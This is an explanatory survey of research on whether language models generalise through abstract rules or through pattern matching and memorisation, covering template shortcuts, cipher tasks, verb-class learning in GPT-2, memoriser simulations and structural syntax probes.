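"Anna's mother" and "Ben's teacher" both appear in the data with the birthplace question and have the same answer there, so a pattern matcher can swap them. When asked for the job of Ben's teacher, it can substitute Anna's mother and answer "nurse". But it can't work out the job of Dev's neighbour, even if she is the same woman, because no question in the data appears with both "Dev's neighbour" and another description.

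The formal definition of pattern matching is generalisation within the *k*-coverage of the training data. Let *D* be the set of training inputs and *f* the function that gives the right answer. Two fragments *a* and *a′*, in the same positions, are functionally *k*-equivalent if *D* contains at least *k* pairs of inputs that are identical except that one has *a* where the other has *a′*, and *f* gives the same answer to both inputs in every such pair. In a graph with a point for every possible input, two inputs are connected if they differ only by a swap of equivalent fragments. The *k*-coverage of *D* is the set of inputs that have a path to some training input.

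The number *k* sets how much evidence a swap requires. In the example *k* is 1, which is risky because Ben's teacher could be a plumber who also happens to come from Lisbon. Requiring agreement on three questions would make that error less likely but would also reduce coverage.

Coverage depends only on the data, so a researcher can calculate it before testing any model, which is much better than choosing the best rule afterwards. But the definition is hard to apply to grammar because it assumes that all inputs have the same length. The kind of swap that matters most for agreement, such as replacing "the keys" with "the keys to the cabinet", makes the sentence longer.

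### Experiments with random tables

Chang and colleagues tested the definition by training small transformers from scratch on artificial tasks. In the main one, a lookup table *f*₁ converts the first two tokens into a hidden value *b*, and a second table *f*₂ converts *b* and the third token into the answer:

answer = *f*₂(*f*₁(*x*₁, *x*₂), *x*₃)

In the example above, *b* would be the woman herself. The training data include the three tokens and the answer, but not *b*. The researchers filled both tables at random so that the model could not exploit any other regularity.

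With 50 possible tokens and 10,000 training examples, the model learned fastest on new inputs that had many shared contexts to support the necessary swap. Accuracy on inputs with little support improved late, even after very long training. Outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, about one in 50. It could hardly have been higher, because a missing entry in a random table can't be inferred from the training data. The experiment therefore measures how far pattern matching can reach when it is the only method available, not how much language models rely on it when there are real rules to learn.

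Chang and colleagues also proved how much data a pattern matcher needs. For *n* possible tokens, the number of training examples must grow roughly as *n* to the power *c*, where

*c* = 2.5 − 0.5/*k*

With *k* = 2 this gives 2.25. The measured exponent was 2.26, so doubling the number of tokens required almost five times as much data. The exponent stayed between 2.13 and 2.28 for models of 68 million to 1.5 billion weights, so larger models did not need less data. But training the models to write out the hidden values before answering reduced the exponent from 2.58 to 1.76 in a version with three tables in sequence.

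The models had much more trouble when the second token affected the answer twice, once through *b* and once directly. Two fragments with the same *b* are then interchangeable only if they also have the same second token. Under the same training schedule, the models did not reach full accuracy even when the training data contained nearly every possible combination, and writing out *b* did not fully solve the problem. One model reached 96% after 36,000 passes through the data, but its activations represented *b* differently for each second token. An interpretability researcher could easily miss *b* in that model despite its high accuracy.

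In the simpler task, the activations for fragments with the same *b* formed tight clusters, and interventions confirmed that the model used them to answer. The model had formed a category that its training data never named, and many people would call that an abstraction. So pattern matching in this sense isn't necessarily superficial, and a model that does it may still have abstract representations.

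Chang and colleagues distinguish two other ways to generalise, both of which can work outside the coverage. One uses a general property of a function. A learner that knows addition is commutative can answer 7 + 12 after seeing only 12 + 7. The other reuses one operation in several places, as a model would if it handled a noun phrase the same way wherever it occurred, including inside another noun phrase. Hierarchical grammar seems to need this kind of reuse. Their account also fits the "reversal curse", in which models trained on "B is a parent of A" fail to infer "A is a child of B". The first sentence gives a pattern matcher no evidence about what can be swapped in the second.

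### Sentence templates as a shortcut

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested this in ordinary English using syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. A model they trained answered "France" both to that question and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same template but is meaningless.

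To study the effect under control, they planted a correlation in training data. They took pairs of related names from a dataset built from Wikipedia, such as a place and its country or a work and its genre, and assigned each type of relation its own template. They kept the wording vague so that it would not reveal the relation. They then trained OLMo 2 models of 1, 7 and 13 billion weights on 21,606 of these examples. In the tests, an in-domain prompt uses the template that belongs to the relation, and a cross-domain prompt uses a template that belongs to a different one. Each template comes in five variants, shown here with the country template and the accuracy of the 7-billion-weight Instruct model, a version trained to follow instructions:

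| Variant | Wording between the two names | In-domain | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | is generally understood to have a fundamental association with | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Synonym | is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Antonym | is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Disfluent | operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under | 0.22 | 0.27 |
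| Paraphrase | (a new sentence structure with the same meaning) | 0.75 | 0.63 |

With the exact wording, accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.51 when the template came from another relation. It fell from 0.93 to 0.42 in the smallest Instruct model and from 0.94 to 0.40 in the largest, so size did not help. Models without instruction training had similar losses. Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models had tied sentence structure to subject matter, and that structure can override meaning, since antonyms barely lowered the in-domain scores.

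The large cross-domain drop is convincing evidence that the models learned to use some aspect of the prompt's form. The antonym result is less convincing. To "lack a superficial detachment" is, if anything, to be closely connected, so the two reversals largely cancel out. The disfluent prompts have the same sequence of parts of speech as the antonym prompts but scored 0.22, which suggests that this sequence isn't the whole cue. In the country template, the antonym version keeps "is", "to", "a" and "with" from the original, while the disfluent version keeps only "to". The models may have been responding to these small words as much as to the template.

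The planted data also made the shortcut reasonable to learn, because the wording was vague and only its form indicated which relation a prompt was about. When the researchers combined Catalonia with the template for "what kind of thing is this?", the 7-billion-weight model answered "province". The researchers counted that as an error because they expected "Spain", but "province" is a sensible response to the template. The experiment shows that models can learn to rely on sentence form when it is informative, but not whether they do so when the words of a question make its meaning clear.

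### Templates in models without planted data

Shaib and colleagues used FlanV2, a collection of instructions made by inserting examples from older datasets into fixed templates, to look for naturally occurring correlations. OLMo-2-7B was trained on parts of FlanV2. They could not confirm whether GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini or Llama 4 Maverick had been, so they call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative. The table gives accuracy on the synonym variant, in-domain and then cross-domain, for judging the sentiment of a tweet (Sentiment140) and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (E-SNLI).

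| Model | Sentiment140 | E-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.61 → 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 → 0.44 | 0.53 → 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.44 → 0.21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.84 → 0.81 |

Three of the four models have large drops, but "in-domain" means something different here. The researchers did not know which templates each model had seen with which examples, so they counted a combination as in-domain if the model had already answered it correctly with the original wording. Replacing a few words with synonyms barely changes the prompt, so the model will probably answer correctly again. Any model whose answers vary with wording would score lower on the combinations it first got wrong, even if it had never connected a template with a subject.

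High in-domain accuracy on antonym and disfluent prompts is the clearer sign of reliance on templates by Shaib and colleagues' own criteria. But OLMo-2-7B, the only model known to have trained on the data, scored 0.46 on the antonym prompts and 0.15 on the disfluent ones for Sentiment140. Some of the samples also look very small, since all four of Llama 4's in-domain scores on that task are multiples of one sixth, as they would be with six test items. The natural correlations are plausible, and the researchers report that borrowed templates can change whether a model refuses a harmful request. But these accuracy figures mostly show that answers depend on wording, without establishing why.

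That dependence is well documented elsewhere. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reviews experiments in which changing a problem's names or quantifiers, but not its logic, shifted models' accuracy in predictable ways. Shaib and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Those models had already changed the evidence on an older version of the surface view.

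### What reasoning models changed

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues reasoned that if training on next-word prediction shapes everything a model does, the model should do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty, and better when the right answer is a likely piece of text. This should hold even for tasks with a fixed procedure, where likelihood doesn't affect which answer is right.

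Simple ciphers are a good test of this view. To decode one, the model shifts every letter back by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12, though it is no easier to decode. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. From a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." GPT-4 also decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. Similarly, it reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it was not.

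These figures show that text statistics influenced the answers, but they don't show that GPT-4 had no decoding procedure. It could hardly have produced 13% of the unlikely messages by guessing plausible sentences. A person reading bad handwriting uses both the letters and a sense of what the writer probably meant, and so does worse on strange sentences.

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was trained specifically to reason. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that o1 had nearly closed the gap between common and rare tasks. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for first letters. The gap reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder, such as by having o1 sort words that all began with "i". The likelihood of the answer also still had a large effect. Accuracy on ciphers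 ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

Since o1 is now two years old, the 47% figure is a poor guide to how accurate current models are. The lasting finding is that training for reasoning greatly reduced one effect of text statistics while another remained. A model can evidently be sensitive to likelihood and also able to follow a procedure.

### The reply from mathematics

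The surface view also has to explain what AI systems did in mathematics in 2026. In 2025, Chang and colleagues still listed mathematical reasoning among the areas where language models fell short. *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how an OpenAI model used advanced results from algebraic number theory in May 2026 to refute a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane.

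OpenAI followed this in October with results on 372 open problems, from about 4,000 that it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with complete proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Only 21% were counterexamples, so most of the work was not a search for a single exception. On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers.

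The extreme claim that language models only recite text or follow local word patterns is false. A model can't recite a proof that nobody has written. Short word sequences like those Nguyen counted can't plausibly explain how it writes one either, because a long proof has to remain valid at every step.

In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a technique from his own papers in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative. Using a known technique in a new setting could be the kind of swap that Chang and colleagues define, or it could require the model to understand why the technique works. Nobody has calculated the coverage of a leading model's training data, so nobody can say whether these proofs fell within it.

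The published record doesn't settle this. A proof-checker confirms that the finished argument is valid, but doesn't show how the system found it or how many attempts failed first. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI released prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of its results. The Riemann proof was also a collaboration. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) describes Alpöge guiding the search and Claude making a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

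Even a full account of those proofs would not explain how the same model handles grammar. A model that can prove a new theorem might still make its verbs singular or plural by matching the first noun.

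## The view that abstraction and memorisation have no clean boundary

A third group of researchers doubts that a model's knowledge divides into general rules and particulars. Researchers who look for separate components and those who suspect surface patterns both assume that it does. Chang and colleagues' results cast doubt on that assumption, because models that only swapped interchangeable fragments still formed an abstract category.

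According to the third view, a model stores item-specific and class-level knowledge in the same weights, and the two may be different descriptions of one thing. For the verb "give", a model has to learn item-specific facts, such as that people give advice but rarely sell it. It also has to learn the class-level fact that "give" and "sell" belong to a class of verbs that take a recipient after "to", while "go" and "walk" take a destination there.

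### From stored examples to shared weights

The idea comes from an older debate about whether people store abstractions or only particular instances. In exemplar theories, a category is a collection of remembered instances, and people classify a new case by its similarity to them. On this account, a robin seems more bird-like than a chicken because it resembles more of the birds a person has seen. In abstraction theories, people also store something general. The classic evidence for this is Jean Berko's 1958 finding that children who had never heard the word "wug" could still form the plural "wugs". Jones (2018) observes in *When does abstraction occur in semantic memory* that categorisation researchers converged on exemplar models, while nearly all models that learn word meanings from text store a single abstract representation for each word.

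In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a small neural network that learned English past tenses. Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, see it as the foundation of the no-boundary view because the same connections held both the regular pattern and the behaviour of individual verbs, with no separate part for the rule or the list of exceptions.

In 2020 the psychologist Ben Ambridge argued that speakers store no abstractions at all, then changed his mind within the year. His *Abstractions made of exemplars* (Ambridge, 2020) calls the choice between stored examples and stored abstractions "something of a false dichotomy" and proposes that people store what they hear but re-represent it at several levels of abstraction, as networks like BERT do. *Abstractions are good for brains and machines* (Schuler, Kodner and Caplan, 2020), by critics of Ambridge, maintains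 that storing abstractions is fundamental to what both brains and machines do, and does not adopt his compromise.

The theories can differ on which kind of knowledge comes first, even if learners end up with both. Language models are convenient for testing this because developers can save copies of a model throughout training.

### Verb classes in GPT-2

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, followed GPT-2 small, a 2019 design with 124 million weights, through 450 copies saved during a training run of 400,000 steps. They collected Wikipedia sentences with 35 verbs of the "give" class and 36 verbs of motion, cut each sentence off after "to the", and had the model predict the next word. The fully trained model gives higher probability to words like "public" and "family" after "give" verbs, and to words like "airport" and "scene" after motion verbs. Both classes use "to",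 so any difference in the predictions must come from the verb. A second test compared verbs such as "meet" with verbs such as "spray", using sentences cut off after "with the".

For each verb, Jian and Manning averaged the model's predictions over all its sentences. They then measured how far apart two verbs were with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For probability distributions *P* and *Q*, it is

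*D*(*P*, *Q*) = *H*((*P* + *Q*)/2) − ½[*H*(*P*) + *H*(*Q*)]

where *H* is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is: *H*(*P*) = −Σ *p* ln *p*. If two verbs have identical predictions, averaging them changes nothing and the divergence is 0. If they have no predicted words in common, the average is much more spread out than either one, and the divergence reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.693.

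They used two measures of when learning begins. The item measure is the average divergence between a verb and the others in its class. When it rises above zero, the model has started to treat verbs of the same class differently. The class measure is the number of verbs that are significantly further from the verbs of the other class than from those of their own (*p* < 0.001 on a Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the distances and ignores their sizes).

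The "give" and "go" verb classes began to separate about 50 training steps before verbs within each class began to diverge. In the "with" comparison, the two changes began together. Jian and Manning conclude that the model learns abstractions first. However, the 50-step lead appeared in only one of the two comparisons, and it is short given that the "give" and "go" classes were not furthest apart until about step 3,000.

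In a second experiment, GPT-2 learned which verbs take an object and learned relative clauses such as "the person that they sold the land to". In both cases, class-level behaviour again appeared as soon as any item-level change did. But the model learned relative clauses at different times for different verb classes, with a median onset of step 950 for verbs like "meet" and step 1,900 for verbs like "give". The sentences for the two classes also differed in length and preposition, which may explain some of the delay. If these differences don't explain all of it, the model had learned something more general than a fact about one verb but less general than a rule of English, as one would expect on the no-boundary view.

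Jian and Manning also tested whether the training text alone could produce the class-first order. They built a baseline that counts which words occur within ten tokens of each verb, and gave it increasing amounts of text. The baseline showed the reverse order. Verbs of the "give" class first moved apart, because each had occurred with a few words the others had not, then came back together as their counts began to overlap. The classes separated only after that. Jian and Manning took the contrast as evidence that GPT-2 has a bias towards abstraction that a memoriser lacks.

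### Memorisers that appear to learn classes first

Houghton and Kapatsinski tested that inference with simulated learners that have no abstractions. Each learner keeps a separate record for every verb, and nothing it learns about one verb affects another. The 71 artificial verbs fall into two classes, as in the original experiment. Each verb favours 50 words from a vocabulary of 1,000. It shares some of these words with all the other verbs and some only with verbs in its own class, and the rest are largely specific to it.

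Jian and Manning had read the onsets off their graphs, so Houghton and Kapatsinski had to choose exact criteria. They dated the class onset to when 10% of verbs first pass the Mann-Whitney test, and the item onset to when average divergence within classes exceeds 0.01 and stays above it for three consecutive checks.

Their first learner has no noise. It starts by giving every word the same probability and moves smoothly towards each verb's true distribution:

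estimate = (1 − *α*) × uniform + *α* × true distribution

where *α* rises from 0 to 1 as learning progresses. Over 5,400 runs, the class onset came first in 85%, the item onset came first in 12%, and the remaining 3% failed to show both. The exceptions were mostly runs in which the classes differed little and the verbs' preferences were very uneven.

The difference in criteria explains most of this. When *α* is small, every divergence is roughly proportional to *α*², so the distances are tiny but already in their final order. A test based on ranks can detect that order almost immediately, whereas one that requires a distance of 0.01 can't be met until the distances have grown.

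The second learner counts words, like Jian and Manning's baseline. After *n* observations of a verb, its estimate for a word is

probability = (count of the word + *k*) / (*n* + *kV*)

where *V* is the size of the vocabulary. The constant *k* acts as a number of imaginary sightings of every word before learning begins. With a low *k*, each real observation changes the estimate a lot, and with a high *k* it changes the estimate very little.

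Suppose the vocabulary is just "public", "family", "airport" and "scene". The learner first sees "give" with "family", "sell" with "public" and "go" with "airport". If *k* is 0.01, its estimate for "family" after "give" jumps from 0.25 to 1.01/1.04, or 0.97. If *k* is 10, it rises only to 11/41, or 0.27. After ten observations of each verb, say "give" has occurred with "family" six times and "public" four times, "sell" the other way round, and "go" with "airport" six times and "scene" four times. These are the resulting divergences:

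| | *k* = 0.01, one observation | *k* = 0.01, ten observations | *k* = 10, one observation | *k* = 10, ten observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "give" and "sell" | 0.63 | 0.020 | 0.0006 | 0.0013 |
| "give" and "go" | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.0006 | 0.021 |

With the low *k*, the distance between "give" and "sell" is far above the 0.01 threshold after one observation, but "give" is still no closer to "sell" than to "go". The item onset therefore comes first, and the two verbs later move back together, as they did in Jian and Manning's baseline. With the high *k*, "give" is clearly closer to "sell" than to "go" after ten observations, but the distance between "give" and "sell" is still well below the threshold. The class onset therefore comes first, although only *k* has changed.

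The full simulation, with 27,000 runs, shows the same reversal:

| *k* | Class first | Item first | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 98% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 41% | 17% |
| 1 | 70% | 17% | 10% |

Jian and Manning's baseline used *k* = 0.5, the value at which the simulated learner was evenly split, but the two values aren't comparable because smoothing adds *kV* imaginary observations for each verb. That is 500 in the simulation, and about 25,000 in the baseline if it spread its smoothing over all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. Real verbs also differ in frequency, and when Houghton and Kapatsinski made the frequencies unequal, the switch moved to a *k* of about 3 to 5. The simulation therefore can't show which *k*, if any, would reverse the order in the baseline. Rerunning the baseline on the original text with several values of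 *k* would test this directly.

### Two claims of different strength

Houghton and Kapatsinski draw two conclusions. The first is that the order of the onsets can't show that a model learns abstractions first. The simulation supports this well, because a single memoriser that produced the class-first order would have been enough to establish it, and they found thousands of runs in which one did.

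The objection probably extends to some of Jian and Manning's other evidence. They found that the probability of a noun like "airport" rose and fell together across verbs of motion for longer than across the two classes. The noiseless memoriser would show something similar, because its probability for "airport" rises steadily for every verb that favours the word and falls for the others. Houghton and Kapatsinski did not simulate the experiment on relative clauses, so the objection does not yet affect that evidence.

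They write that they could not check their criteria against GPT-2 because the saved copies are not public. This seems to be a mistake. Stanford CRFM (2021), the research centre that trained the models, saved 610 copies of each one. It released some immediately and offered the rest on request, and its *Download Models* page now links to them, so either side could run the check. Jian and Manning do not appear to have published a reply as of early December 2026.

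Houghton and Kapatsinski acknowledge that GPT-2 isn't necessarily a memoriser just because a memoriser can produce the pattern, and there is good evidence that it isn't the kind they simulated. Kapatsinski (2026), in *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling*, added 110 new symbols to GPT-2 and trained it on short artificial strings. Each new symbol came before either X or Y, which divided the symbols into two groups, and every string ended in A or B. The ending depended partly on the symbol's group and partly on the particular symbol. After one pass through the data, GPT-2 treated all the symbols that came before X alike. By the twentieth pass, it had learned to distinguish them. Its predictions were most accurate at around the eleventh pass, when it relied on the group mainly for symbols that were rare in the training data.

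Statisticians call this partial pooling, and it has a simple form:

estimate = *w* × (the item's own average) + (1 − *w*) × (the group's average), with *w* = *n*/(*n* + *c*)

*n* is the number of observations of the item, and *c* is larger when the members of the group behave alike. If *c* is 4, an item's own record contributes a fifth of its estimate after one observation and four fifths after 16.

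The smoothed-count formula can be rewritten in the same way, with *w* = *n*/(*n* + *kV*). But the memoriser gives the remaining weight, 1 − *w*, to the uniform distribution, while a learner that pools gives it to the average for the class. The two should therefore differ most on rare words, for which *w* is small. Suppose a model meets an invented verb once, in "daxed the painting to the family". After "daxed the painting to the", a memoriser would give "public" and "airport" the same probability, and a model that pools would give "public" a higher one. Studdiford and Misra's models passed a comparable test for grammatical number by choosing the right verb form for nouns they had learned only from pictures.

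Houghton and Kapatsinski cite the pooling result but argue that pooling needn't involve abstraction. It might happen simply because a network represents similar words in similar ways, without encoding class membership anywhere.

They therefore also conclude that the distinction between item-specific and abstract knowledge may be ill-defined for networks that spread information over many weights. Some of what distinguishes "give" from "go" is also true of "sell". A model that learns which words follow "give" has therefore learned most of what puts "give" in its class, and there may be no separate class knowledge to find.

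The simulation doesn't support this claim, because its learners store each verb as a separate table of numbers instead of spreading information over shared weights. The distinction is also well defined in the simulated data, since Houghton and Kapatsinski specified which words belong to a class and which to a single verb. For real verbs, too, a researcher can subtract the average distribution for a class from the distribution for "give". Something inside a model may or may not correspond to those two parts, and the fact that one part contains information about the other doesn't settle the question. A convincing case for the claim would need either a proof that the parts can't be separated in networks with shared weights or a series of competent attempts to separate them that failed.

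### Measuring both in one model

In September 2026, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott came closer to such a test in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*. They trained small transformers on artificial languages and tried to measure generalisation and memorisation together. One language has 60 words in six categories of ten. Every sentence contains one word from each of categories A to E, in that order, with a word from the sixth category at the beginning or the end.

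This lets us calculate how much of a model's success the grammar can explain. A model that has learned nothing gives each of the 60 words the same probability in all six positions, so it needs 6 × log₂ 60, or 35.44 bits, to specify a sentence. A model that has learned the grammar perfectly but has memorised no particular sentence gives the two million grammatical sentences equal probability, so it needs log₂ 2,000,000, or 20.93 bits. The difference, 14.51 bits, is the most that grammar can save. If a model saves more than that on a sentence from its training data, it must have memorised something about that sentence.

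At first, the savings on training sentences and on new ones grew together towards 14.51 bits. The smallest model's savings stayed close to that level. In the two larger models, the savings then rose on training sentences and fell on new ones, most strongly in the largest. By the end, the largest model assigned a higher probability to nearly every training sentence tested than to the new sentences.

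In the other experiment, Wang and colleagues looked at the space in which a model represents words. The language had a category M, whose words always came before words from N, and a category P, whose words came before words from Q. They drew a straight line from the average position of the M words to that of the P words, and gave the model artificial words from points along it. Early in training, the model predicted N words after points near the M end and Q words after points near the P end, and its predictions changed smoothly in between. Wang and colleagues therefore describe a category as a continuous region, which includes places where no actual word lies. With much more training, this structure broke down in the largest model. It no longer predicted N words even after the centre of the M region, although it still did fairly well with real M words.

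Wang and colleagues describe the boundary between generalisation and memorisation as gradient. The transition was gradual, but a model can move gradually from one kind of knowledge to another even if the two are distinct, and the paper's own measure assigns an exact number of bits to grammar. English has no such baseline, because nobody has a complete grammar from which to calculate how many bits a sentence should take.

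The later stages may also have little relevance to ordinary language models. In the first experiment, the models went through their million training sentences 128 times, and in the second, the larger models went through 8,000 sequences 4,000 times. Wang and colleagues turned off the usual safeguards against memorisation, such as a penalty on large weights.

### Whether interventions can separate them

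Learning curves show only what a model predicts at each stage of training. An intervention might do better because it changes only part of the model. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a case in which this worked. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so that 55 + 71 = 13. The model first memorised the sums in its training data and failed on others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. It had learned to represent numbers as angles and add them by rotation.

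At various points in training, the researchers disabled the components that carry out the rotation, to see how well the model did from memory alone. They also disabled everything else, to see how well the rotation did by itself. The general method had been forming for some time before accuracy on new sums jumped, which happened when the penalty on large weights had removed the memorised answers. Both kinds of knowledge had existed in one small network, and the researchers could still separate them by ablation, so storing two things in one set of weights doesn't make them inseparable.

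Here memorisation came first and generalisation later, the reverse of the order Wang and colleagues found. The two studies used different tasks, and only the addition model was trained with a penalty on large weights. This is another reason not to conclude much from which kind of knowledge comes first.

Verbs are a harder case than clock arithmetic. A model that can add no longer needs memorised sums, but a model that has learned the class of verbs like "give" still needs information specific to "give". Researchers could test whether the two are separable by finding the direction in a model's activations that distinguishes the "give" class from the "go" class, and removing it. If the model no longer favoured recipients after "give" but still favoured the particular words that usually accompany it, and if a newly learned verb of the same class changed in the same way, the class knowledge would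 be separable from knowledge of the individual verb. If every attempt damaged both together, that would support the no-boundary view, though the researchers might also have chosen the wrong direction. Other evidence is mixed. Editing weights to remove memorised text affects other abilities to varying degrees, while some networks that follow different rules fall into distinct clusters.

Beckmann and Queloz suggest that a boundary could also be hard to find because language models usually combine several mechanisms in parallel to solve a problem. When Claude 3.5, a model from 2024, added 36 and 59, one pathway put the sum at roughly 92 and others worked out its final digits, and together they gave 95. When it completed "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway made all sports more likely, which resembles class-level knowledge, and another connected Jordan with basketball, which resembles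 item-specific knowledge. Researchers could trace these two pathways separately even though both contributed to the same word.

The claim that a model is a mixture of mechanisms differs from Houghton and Kapatsinski's. If it is right, asking whether the model as a whole has abstracted or memorised may be pointless, but the question still makes sense for each mechanism. A wrong answer is then also poor evidence that the model lacks the general method. Beckmann and Queloz cite work on logical arguments in which a model had a circuit that processed the arguments' form correctly, but other mechanisms, which responded to whether the content was plausible, often overrode it.

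## Whether finding a syntax tree in the activations shows that the model uses it

If a model combines several mechanisms, one of them could apply a rule over phrases even on sentences where the model's final answer is wrong. Researchers have looked for such a mechanism by searching the model's activations for a representation of the sentence's structure. They have often found one, but showing that the model uses it is much harder.

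Linguists often represent sentence structure as a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an online article, uses the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The sentence contains the string "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one who has no food. In the tree, "chef" is one link away from "was", and "store" is four links away. A model that tracked these distances could ignore agreement attractors, because a verb is closer in the tree to its subject than to any noun in between.

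### Distances between words

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, searched for such distances in BERT and in ELMo, an older model built from LSTMs. Each word *i* in a sentence has a list of activations, *h*ᵢ. The structural probe is a matrix *B* that transforms these lists, and the predicted distance between two words is

predicted tree distance = ‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖²

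where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers inside. Training adjusts *B*, but not the model, to bring these predictions as close as possible to the distances in sentences that people have parsed:

minimise Σ (1/*n*²) Σ |true distance between *i* and *j* − ‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖²|

The inner sum covers all pairs of words in a sentence of *n* words, and the outer sum covers all the sentences.

Take the sentence "Keys to cabinets rust". Its tree is a chain in which "rust" links to "keys", "keys" to "to", and "to" to "cabinets". Suppose a model's activations are (0, 0, 0, 5) for "rust" and (1, 1, 1, −2) for "cabinets", and the fourth number has to do with meaning. The squared distance between the two lists is 1 + 1 + 1 + 49 = 52, which has nothing to do with the tree. If *B* discards the fourth number, the squared distance is 3, the number of links between the words. With suitable activations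 for the other two words, the whole sentence looks like this:

| Word | Activations after *B* | Squared distance from "rust" | Links from "rust" | Positions from "rust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keys | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| to | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| cabinets | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Squared distances suit trees because of Pythagoras' theorem. If every link is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others, the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them. In practice, *B* has to combine about a thousand numbers for each word. Hewitt and Manning found that reducing them to 64 or 128 was as accurate as keeping more.

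The predicted distances give a tree when all the words are joined by the set of links with the smallest total distance. On newspaper sentences, 82.5% of the links were correct for the best layer of BERT-large and 77.0% for ELMo. Linking each word to the next gets 48.9% right, and an LSTM layer with random weights, placed on top of ELMo's basic word vectors, reached 59.8%. Training therefore accounts for a little over 20 of BERT's 82.5 points. A similar probe for depth identified the word at the top of the tree about 90% of the time.

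These results were surprising in 2019 because nobody had given either model a syntax tree. But as the online article points out, a probe can show only that a model encodes something "in a manner extractable by my probe".

### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe is trained on parsed sentences, so it might learn some grammar itself and use the activations only to identify the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured a probe's capacity to do this. They invented control tasks whose answers have nothing to do with language. In the control task for parts of speech, every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it in all sentences. In the control task for dependency links, every word in the vocabulary is randomly assigned to link to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The model can't have learned these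 random assignments, so a probe that does well on them must have memorised them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Dependency links, bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
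| Dependency links, one hidden layer | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

The linear and bilinear probes only multiply activations by a matrix, while the others are small neural networks. The network for dependency links learned the random instructions slightly better than real grammar, so its 92.3% score on real grammar is poor evidence about ELMo. A high score on the random instructions shows only that a probe could have memorised the real task, not that it did.

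Selectivity can also distinguish a trained layer from a random one when probe accuracy is almost the same on both. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on a layer with random weights. But selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the random one, which suggests that the probe relied more on memorised words when the layer was random.

Hewitt and Liang did not test the structural probe, but Hewitt and Manning's baselines largely resolve this objection. When they trained the probe on ELMo's word vectors before any context had been added, it got 26.8% of links right, far fewer than they got by linking neighbouring words. The matrix *B* evidently can't parse a sentence from the identities of its words alone.

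### Meaning as a clue to structure

Even a probe that can't parse by itself might reconstruct trees from something other than structure. For example, it could link "dogs" to "bark" because the model represents them as related in meaning. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, trained probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on sentences in which nonce words with the same grammatical form replaced many of the real ones, leaving the correct tree unchanged.

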